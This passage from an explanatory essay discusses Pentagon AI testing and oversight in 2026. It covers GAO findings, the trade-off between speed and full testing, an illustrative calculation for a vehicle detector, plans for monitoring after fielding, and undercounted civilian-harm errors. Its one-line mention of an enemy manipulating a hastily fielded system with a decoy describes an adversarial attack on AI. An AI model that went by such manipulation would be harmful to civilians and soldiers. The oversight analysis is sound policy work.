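Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 had already created a Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute, including testing requirements. Federal law requires operational tests of major weapon programmes before full production, so the board can't waive those. Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of both.

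In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* summarizes answers from the ten officials GAO surveyed. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding.

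Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the answers. The tenets also come from a memo and are not binding. The results show that some teams identify risks without knowing who will watch for them later. GAO selected the ten projects, so the 30 percent that lack a monitoring plan don't necessarily reflect the share across all the department's AI projects.

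The division meant to help these teams is small. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April. A council for sharing advice between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, another gap in meetings could leave the department unable to quickly resolve problems such as inconsistent readings of its guidance. The department agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but GAO told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October.

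### Speed or full testing

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also leads to deaths. The presidential memorandum claims that AI can protect American troops and "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". If so, soldiers and civilians go without that protection while testing continues. Hegseth said in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The April targeting doctrine says that rivals' progress and the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

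Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, made the opposite case in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried rewrite of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might then restrict American forces' use of their bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this could provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system, for example by placing a decoy beside a busy road. The letter also asks whether the department's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. In September, three other Democratic senators wrote that national security agencies seemed to have put rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times.

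Neither side gives figures, but a calculation shows what their disagreement depends on. Suppose analysts working without the detector cause six attacks on civilian vehicles a month. A sound detector would reduce this to three, but one with a hidden fault would raise it to 15. A two-month trial would reveal the fault.

If the detector is sound, the trial costs six civilian vehicles, three for each month of delay. If it is faulty, skipping the trial costs nine extra vehicles a month until somebody notices. With p as the probability that the detector is sound, skipping the trial does less harm on average if:

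6 × p > 9 × (months until somebody notices) × (1 − p)

The army needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the detector is sound if somebody would notice a fault after two months, and about 95 percent sure if nobody would notice for a year. An army with good monitoring can therefore take a risk that would be reckless without it. Both figures would be lower if the calculation included soldiers whom a working detector might have saved.

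Better organisation can ease the conflict. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes another GAO review, which compared the department with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early and test repeatedly during development, and GAO concluded that the department could buy weapons faster if it did more of this. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. For the road detector, a tester who joined in the first month could have asked for overhead pictures of civilian lorries before the developer began training.

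### Monitoring after fielding

Once the road detector is in use, the army should keep checking a random sample of its flags, including both those that analysts accepted and those they rejected. Someone who did not make the original judgement should decide what each vehicle was, using later images, number plates or the place where it stopped. The army should also check some vehicles that the detector did not flag, because otherwise the figures would leave out the trucks it missed.

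A small sample can reveal a large change. If staff check 10 flags a day, they check 70 in a week. At the tested error rate of 24 percent, about 17 of these should be wrong. The army could set an alarm to go off when staff find at least 24 wrong flags in a week. Chance alone would trigger it about one week in 30, but if the error rate rose to 40 percent, the alarm would go off in the first week about 86 percent of the time.

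Other figures can change before anyone has checked a flag. The detector may label more vehicles "unidentified", its confidence scores may fall, or the number of flags per 1,000 vehicles may rise. None of these proves that the detector has become worse, since more flags could mean more army trucks. If analysts start rejecting a smaller share of flags, the detector may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped looking carefully. Planting a few known errors among the flags would help to show which.

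The army should also decide before fielding which events require a new test.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains or compresses the detector | Benchmark and look-alikes, with new vehicles |
| The drone gets a new camera or computer | Benchmark with images from the new camera, and a short staged trial for delays |
| The drone moves to another region, or the season changes | Traffic mix, local look-alikes and new backgrounds |
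| The enemy adopts new camouflage or decoys | Recall on the altered trucks, and false alarms on similar civilian vehicles |
| Analysts get more drones or less time | The share of false flags they catch |
| The detector's flags begin to trigger attacks without review | Everything, with a new legal review |

Directive 3000.09 has similar triggers for the weapons it covers. After the first operational test, developers' changes must be tested to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ". Scharre calls this rule "particularly consequential". But the directive does not define "substantially", and a developer may consider a change small when it has a large effect on the system's performance on one type of lorry.

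Testing every update in full may be impossible. A developer who retrained the detector every week would need about 100,000 new civilian vehicles a year for the 1,950-vehicle test. The evaluator could instead compare each new version with the old one on the same recent footage, and keep the new version out of use until the developer has explained any new false flags. The army can then run the full test only for larger changes and at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months.

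Staff also need a way to act on what they find. Before the strike on the Minab school, an analyst's correction was recorded in a tool with no link to the target database. For the road detector, reports of confirmed errors should go to the developer, the evaluator and every unit that uses the same version. An officer outside those units should have the authority to switch the detector off.

### Errors that nobody counts

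The most important errors, those that end in an attack, are also the easiest to miss. Suppose the army attacks 200 vehicles, and 20 of them are civilian. Relatives or journalists report eight of the attacks, and investigators confirm that five hit civilian vehicles. If the army divides 5 by 200, it gets an error rate of 2.5 percent instead of the true 10 percent, because it is counting the 192 attacks nobody investigated as correct.

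If investigators examined 40 of the attacks at random, they would expect to find about four errors, an error rate of 10 percent with an upper bound of about 21 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it isn't biased towards places where survivors have a phone and someone to report to. Investigators would need the images from before each attack, since a burnt lorry may be hard to identify. They would also need sources outside the military. In Somalia, for example, even Airwars' lowest estimate of civilian deaths is far above the number that US forces confirm.

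Attacks that nobody reviews afterwards can also make the next version of the detector worse. If the developer trains it on images of past targets, using the analysts' original identifications as labels, 15 of the 20 civilian vehicles will be labelled as military trucks, and the new version will be more likely to flag similar civilian vehicles.
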